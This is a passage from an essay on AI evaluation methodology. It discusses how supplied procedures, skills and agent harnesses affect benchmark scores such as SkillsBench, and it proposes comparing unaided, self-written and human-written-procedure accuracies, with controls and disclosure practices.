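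Settings outside the prompt can do part of the model's work. Jojic and colleagues ended their worked examples with the words "END OF EXECUTION". The text versions of GPT-3 often stopped there on their own, but the versions trained on code tended to continue, inventing new problems and solving them until they ran out of tokens. If a harness cuts off the output at "END", the output ends in the right place for both kinds of model. A reader who doesn't know about the cutoff would think the code-trained versions had stopped on their own.

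The harness also affects how much a model gains from a procedure. With curated skills, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 60.8% of attempts at SkillsBench tasks in Google's Gemini CLI and 52.8% in OpenHands, an open-source harness. Without skills, the scores differed by only 2.2 points. Li and colleagues list an 8,000-token limit on the agent's history, beyond which the harness drops the oldest turns. An agent could therefore read a skill early in a long task and lose it before finishing.

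Researchers should also publish records of their runs. Li and colleagues released their tasks, their harness and many run records, but not the sessions in which GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote their own skills. Readers can see the instructions these models received, but not how the models arrived at their procedures.

### Who wrote the procedure, and what they knew

Someone who has seen the test items can fit a procedure to them, deliberately or not. The ARC Prize Foundation considers it impossible to ensure that developers haven't used its public games, and *ARC-AGI-3* gives this as one reason for keeping scores on those games off the official leaderboard. When unseen items aren't available, readers need to know what the author had seen. They also need to know how many drafts the author tried, because someone who tests 50 prompts on the same items and keeps the best has used those items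 to choose it.

A prompt's author can also know too much about the test without having seen any of its items. Anyone who knows SCAN's grammar, for example, could write the whole prompt from that alone. Researchers should therefore disclose whether the author knew the rule behind the items, had read the checking program, or had studied the model's usual mistakes.

In SkillsBench, contributors supplied the skills for their own tasks. Li and colleagues wanted the skills to come from public collections or contributors' earlier experience, which limits how closely a skill can fit its task. But contributors had to test each task with and without its skills before submitting it, so they knew whether the skills worked.

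The same questions apply when a model writes the procedure. The optimiser in Skill∞ could read test code and reference solutions for its practice tasks, and a reader who didn't know this would give it too much credit for discovering the procedure.

### Three accuracies

An evaluator can learn more about discovery and execution by running the same test under three conditions:

- *A*₀ is the accuracy when the model gets the task statement and no method for the task. It is the unaided score.
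- *A*_self is the accuracy when the model first writes a procedure and a fresh copy of the model then attempts the task with it.
- *A*_human is the accuracy when the model gets a procedure that a person wrote.

The test items, tools, harness, reasoning settings and number of attempts should be the same in all three. The report should also state how much work went into writing the procedure, whether a person or the model wrote it.

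The difference *A*_human − *A*_self suggests how much success the model loses by failing to discover procedures as good as a person's. The remaining failures, 1 − *A*_human, happen even with a person's procedure, which suggests that the model has trouble executing it.

Even in an ideal experiment, however, the first quantity is not a pure measure of discovery. Suppose, as in the discussion of the Tower of Hanoi, that the model finds a working method with probability *d* and carries out a working method correctly with probability *e*. If the person's procedure always works, then

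*A*_self = *d* × *e* and *A*_human = *e*,

so *A*_human − *A*_self = *e*(1 − *d*). A model that never finds a method and carries out a supplied one only 20% of the time has a gap of 20 points. A model that finds a method 70% of the time and carries it out 90% of the time has a gap of 27 points, although it is much better at discovery. The ratio *A*_self/*A*_human equals *d* under these assumptions, so it is worth reporting next to the difference.

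The value of *A*_self also depends on the conditions under which the model writes its procedure. In the Skill∞ experiment, the model's skills were 13.5 points behind curated ones when it had no practice and 4.3 points ahead after it practiced with feedback.

### GPT-5.5 on SkillsBench

Li and colleagues ran all three conditions with GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness:

| Quantity | Value (%) |
|---|---|
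| *A*₀ | 46.8 |
| *A*_self | 35.5 |
| *A*_human | 66.5 |
| *A*_human − *A*_self | 31.0 |
| 1 − *A*_human | 33.5 |

On a simple reading, GPT-5.5 would succeed in 35.5% of attempts by itself, fail in 31.0% because it lacked a good procedure, and fail in 33.5% because it couldn't carry one out.

The unaided score contradicts this reading. If *A*_self/*A*_human measured how often GPT-5.5 finds a working method, the rate would be 0.53, but the same calculation with *A*₀ gives 0.70. GPT-5.5 evidently found more working methods when it simply attempted the tasks, so at least part of the 31-point gap comes from how the experiment produced and delivered the self-written skills. For example, the agents often ignored these skills, and the model had instructions not to solve the task while writing them.

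The self-written condition also differed between models. Codex and Gemini CLI wrote one set of skills per task and reused it for all three attempts, so one bad skill could affect every attempt. Claude Code wrote new skills for each attempt and ran at a higher reasoning setting than in the condition without skills.

The score with human-written skills has its own problems. The selection of tasks favoured human procedures. A skill also lengthens the agent's context, and no condition added the same amount of other text. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing skills with irrelevant text or plain documentation.

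The remaining 33.5% are not all failures of execution either, since a skill may be incomplete or the agent may never open it. Some failures on SkillsBench are also hard to classify. In an earthquake task, an agent used the right distance formula but the wrong coordinates for a plate boundary, and got 3,562 kilometres instead of 3,878. In another task, an agent that had to extract five formulas from a document produced six entries because it included headings.

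Running each task several times can help classify a model's failures. As Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out, two agents can have the same accuracy even though one fails the same tasks every time and the other fails different tasks on each run. If a model always fails a task despite a supplied procedure, the procedure may lack something the model needs, whereas occasional failures are probably slips. The inference isn't certain, because slips can also be frequent, as when o4-mini miscopied some rows in Checker Jumping more than half the time. The Princeton researchers used five runs per task in their own work, and SkillsBench used three.

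The scores also need error bars. The formula that Li and colleagues use gives a score of 46.8% over 261 attempts a 95% confidence interval of about ±6 points. It treats the attempts as independent, but the three attempts at each task tend to have the same result. If they always did, there would be only 87 independent results and the interval would be about ±10 points. Comparing the conditions task by task usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference, because some tasks are hard in every condition.

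To compare models, Li and colleagues also report the *normalised gain*, (*A*_human − *A*₀)/(1 − *A*₀), which is the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible. It is 37.0% for GPT-5.5 in Codex. In OpenHands, it is 38.1% for GLM 5.1 and 15.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, so having less room to improve doesn't fully explain Claude's smaller gain from the skills.

### Controls

Three scores cannot show which part of a prompt caused a gain, or whether the model followed the procedure at all. Further comparisons can rule out particular explanations:

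| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Remove only the decomposition | The solved examples, or the extra text, account for the gain |
| Corrupt the rule | The model ignores the procedure and uses a method it already knows |
| Use an unfamiliar rule | The model remembers the method from training |
| Lengthen the inputs | The model copies patterns that fit only short examples |
| Test a sibling task | The procedure works only on the items its author had in mind |
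| Spend equal effort on every model's prompt | One model wins because someone tuned its prompt more carefully |

Removing only the decomposition is hard. The chain-of-thought condition for SCAN also lacked the separate calls and the answers carried forward. A stricter control would keep several calls but not tell the model how to split the command, and it would replace the splitting exemplars with other text of the same length.

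A corrupted rule is most informative when it leads to a definite wrong answer. An evaluator could not use the false equations in Hattie Zhou and colleagues' addition prompt to tell a model that followed a wrong rule from one that was confused. With parity, an evaluator could tell them apart by changing the rule so that the bit flips at each 0 instead of each 1. The two rules give opposite answers for any string with an odd number of digits, such as 1 0 1 1 0 1 0, which has four 1s and three 0s. On such strings, a model that follows the prompt would almost always be wrong, one that relies on its own method would almost always be right, and one that guesses would be right about half the time.

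Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised Blocksworld even when random strings replaced every name, so changing the names in a familiar task does not make the rule unfamiliar. It is safer to generate the rule at random, as Samiei and colleagues did with their tables of states and actions. The evaluator should then check that the model needs the supplied information to pass the test, and needs nothing else. Lencevicius made such a check before the main memory experiment. GPT-6 Luna answered all 160 questions correctly when the prompt repeated the relevant fact just before the question, but only 19 when the fact was missing, close to the 16 expected from guessing. For a supplied procedure, the evaluator can first run the test without the rule, which should give scores near chance. The evaluator can then give the model single steps with everything it needs to complete them, which should give scores near 100%.

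Longer inputs test whether the model can continue the procedure beyond its examples. Some decline in accuracy is normal, because errors compound over more steps even if the model follows each step equally well. A much steeper decline than compounding alone would cause suggests another problem, such as lost records or a limit on output length.

A *sibling task* is similar enough to the original that a general procedure should also work on it. According to Jojic and colleagues, a model given their bubble-sort prompt, which contains only numbers, can also sort letters alphabetically or animals by size. This is evidence that the model took a general method from the example. The Duke harness helped Claude Opus 4.6 greatly on one ARC-AGI-3 game and not at all on another, so a report that covered only the first game would have been misleading.

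Evaluators must also decide how similar the sibling should be to the original task. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a test for keeping games different from one another. Two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. An evaluator could use the same test to find tasks that share most of a method.

A fair comparison may use a different prompt for each model. Hattie Zhou and colleagues fitted the size of their multiplication steps to code-davinci-002, so their prompt might suit another model less well. To keep the effort equal, each model should get the same number of prompt revisions, the same practice items and the same budget. Evaluators can then run every model with every prompt to see whether a model leads only with the prompt tuned for it.

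### Measuring how much help the model got

One way to compare amounts of help is to measure them in bits. Choosing among *k* equally likely options takes log₂ *k* bits, so a hint that picks one of four equally likely approaches provides two bits.

This count limits how many answers a fixed prompt could contain. The parity rule from level 5 takes about 190 characters, or roughly 1,500 bits in ordinary text encoding. A table of answers for all six-digit strings needs only 64 bits, one for each string, so a 1,500-bit prompt could easily contain it. The table for 20-digit strings needs more than a million bits and would not fit. A model that gets thousands of random 20-digit strings right with this prompt cannot be looking up the answers in it, but the prompt still contains the whole rule.

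Hints for individual items are different because the information in them adds up. A person who picks the best of four next moves at ten points in a task contributes up to 20 bits, or up to 2,000 bits over 100 such tasks. These hints need not help on a new task. The size of the answer also matters, since two bits are enough to give away the answer to a four-option multiple-choice question.

The help in SkillsBench is more specific than a single fixed prompt but less specific than hints for each item. Each of the 87 tasks comes with its own skills, but these should also work on similar problems. The median SKILL.md file in public collections is 4.8 kilobytes, so even one file of that size per task would total more than 400 kilobytes of advice.

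Bits measure the amount of information, not its value. In the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, a single bit determines which way the smallest disk circulates, and the whole solution depends on it. Long advice, on the other hand, can be nearly useless. On SkillsBench, the gain was 21.5 points for tasks with skill documentation of standard length and 0.7 points for those with the longest documentation. Only five tasks had the longest documentation, and Li and colleagues did not vary the length of the skills for a given task, so the tasks themselves may explain part of the difference.

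A more useful measure is the least help a model needs to succeed. An evaluator could test a model at each of the six levels of help in the parity example, from the bare question to one digit at a time, and report the first level at which it reaches a chosen accuracy. The report should also state whether every item came with the same help and whether anyone added more after seeing the model's work.

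### Independent ability and what users could achieve

A paper that claims a model can do a task independently needs to report the model's score without a supplied procedure. This score matters most for new problems, because no one has yet found a procedure to supply.

To estimate what people could do with a model, evaluators need the assisted score. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the main method, *elicitation*, where evaluators try to bring out a trained model's abilities with better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or a better harness. Without it, they might seriously underestimate what skilled or malicious users could do. The institute cites research in which such methods improved performance by the same amount as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have.

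A low score is poor evidence that a model is safe if the model was tested without a supplied procedure. The evidence is stronger if the model scored low when given one, but it applies only to the procedures that the evaluators tried.

The AI Security Institute also points out that malicious users differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. If only a specialist could write the procedure, *A*_human estimates what that specialist could do with the model. A novice might get a result closer to *A*₀ or *A*_self. But once someone publishes the procedure, a novice can paste it into a prompt, so evaluators should also consider how easily people could find it.

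Assisted scores may also help with forecasting, because they can indicate what later models will do unaided. In Blocksworld, for example, Gemini 3 Pro came up with the method that researchers had supplied to GPT-4. But a company choosing a model for a particular job needs the score with the prompt and harness that its staff will use.

### What official guidance covers

Official guidance covers prompts and harnesses in some detail but barely addresses who found the method. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide to automated tests of language models, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to the researchers at Princeton University, the draft recommends that evaluators document their test settings, consider publishing results for individual items, and qualify their claims. It also describes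 releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, published more guidance for outside evaluators. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends recording every change to a prompt, the reason for it and its effect on the results. It also recommends keeping full logs and recording the prompt templates, the model version, the company that runs the model and the exact code version.

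The network recommends dividing test items into three sets: two to five items for exploration, typically 70–80% for tuning the prompt, and 20–30% for the final score. It calls tuning on the final items one of the most common and consequential mistakes. But this separation only stops people from fitting a prompt to particular items. It would not affect a SCAN prompt written from the grammar, because the rules are the same in all three sets.

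The guidance includes no recommendation to disclose who wrote a supplied procedure or what that person knew about the task, or to report the score without the procedure. Its general recommendation to measure the components of an ability separately could fill part of this gap, because discovering a procedure and executing it are two such components.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends always using the same scoring when comparing models, but allows prompts to differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. A prompt that suits a model badly is a poor test of its abilities. The guidance includes no method for equalizing the effort spent on each model's prompt.

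It does not cover the interpretation of results, where evaluators would have to decide whether a score reflects discovering a procedure or executing a supplied one. It also does not cover tests of agents, although many supplied procedures now reach models through agent harnesses. For harness design, the network refers evaluators to NIST's draft, an example protocol from the independent evaluator METR, and a research paper on building agent benchmarks.

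### Wording the claim

The claim should describe the work the model did. If the prompt contained a complete method, the model "carried out" that method. If an agent picked a suitable skill from several, it "chose and carried out" a procedure. Researchers should write that a model "found" a method only if neither the prompt nor the harness contained it, and should add a warning if the model probably saw it in training. If they write that a model "solved" the task, they should mention the help it got in the same sentence, because readers often repeat a headline score without the conditions.

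Writing down a claim before running the test can keep researchers from changing it to suit the results. Lencevicius fixed the predictions and main analyses before the first paid run, then published a list of later changes, including some made after seeing results. Someone planning a test with a supplied procedure could record in advance whether it tests discovery, selection or execution, and which result would count against the claim.

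For GPT-5.5's results on SkillsBench, a suitable statement would be:

GPT-5.5, running in Codex, made three attempts at each of 87 SkillsBench tasks. It passed 46.8% of attempts without skills, 35.5% with skills it had written without practice, and 66.5% with skills that the task contributors had written or chosen. The agent decided which skills to open, did the work and decided when to stop. GPT-5.5 benefited from the supplied procedures, but the experiment did not test whether it could discover equally good ones through practice.
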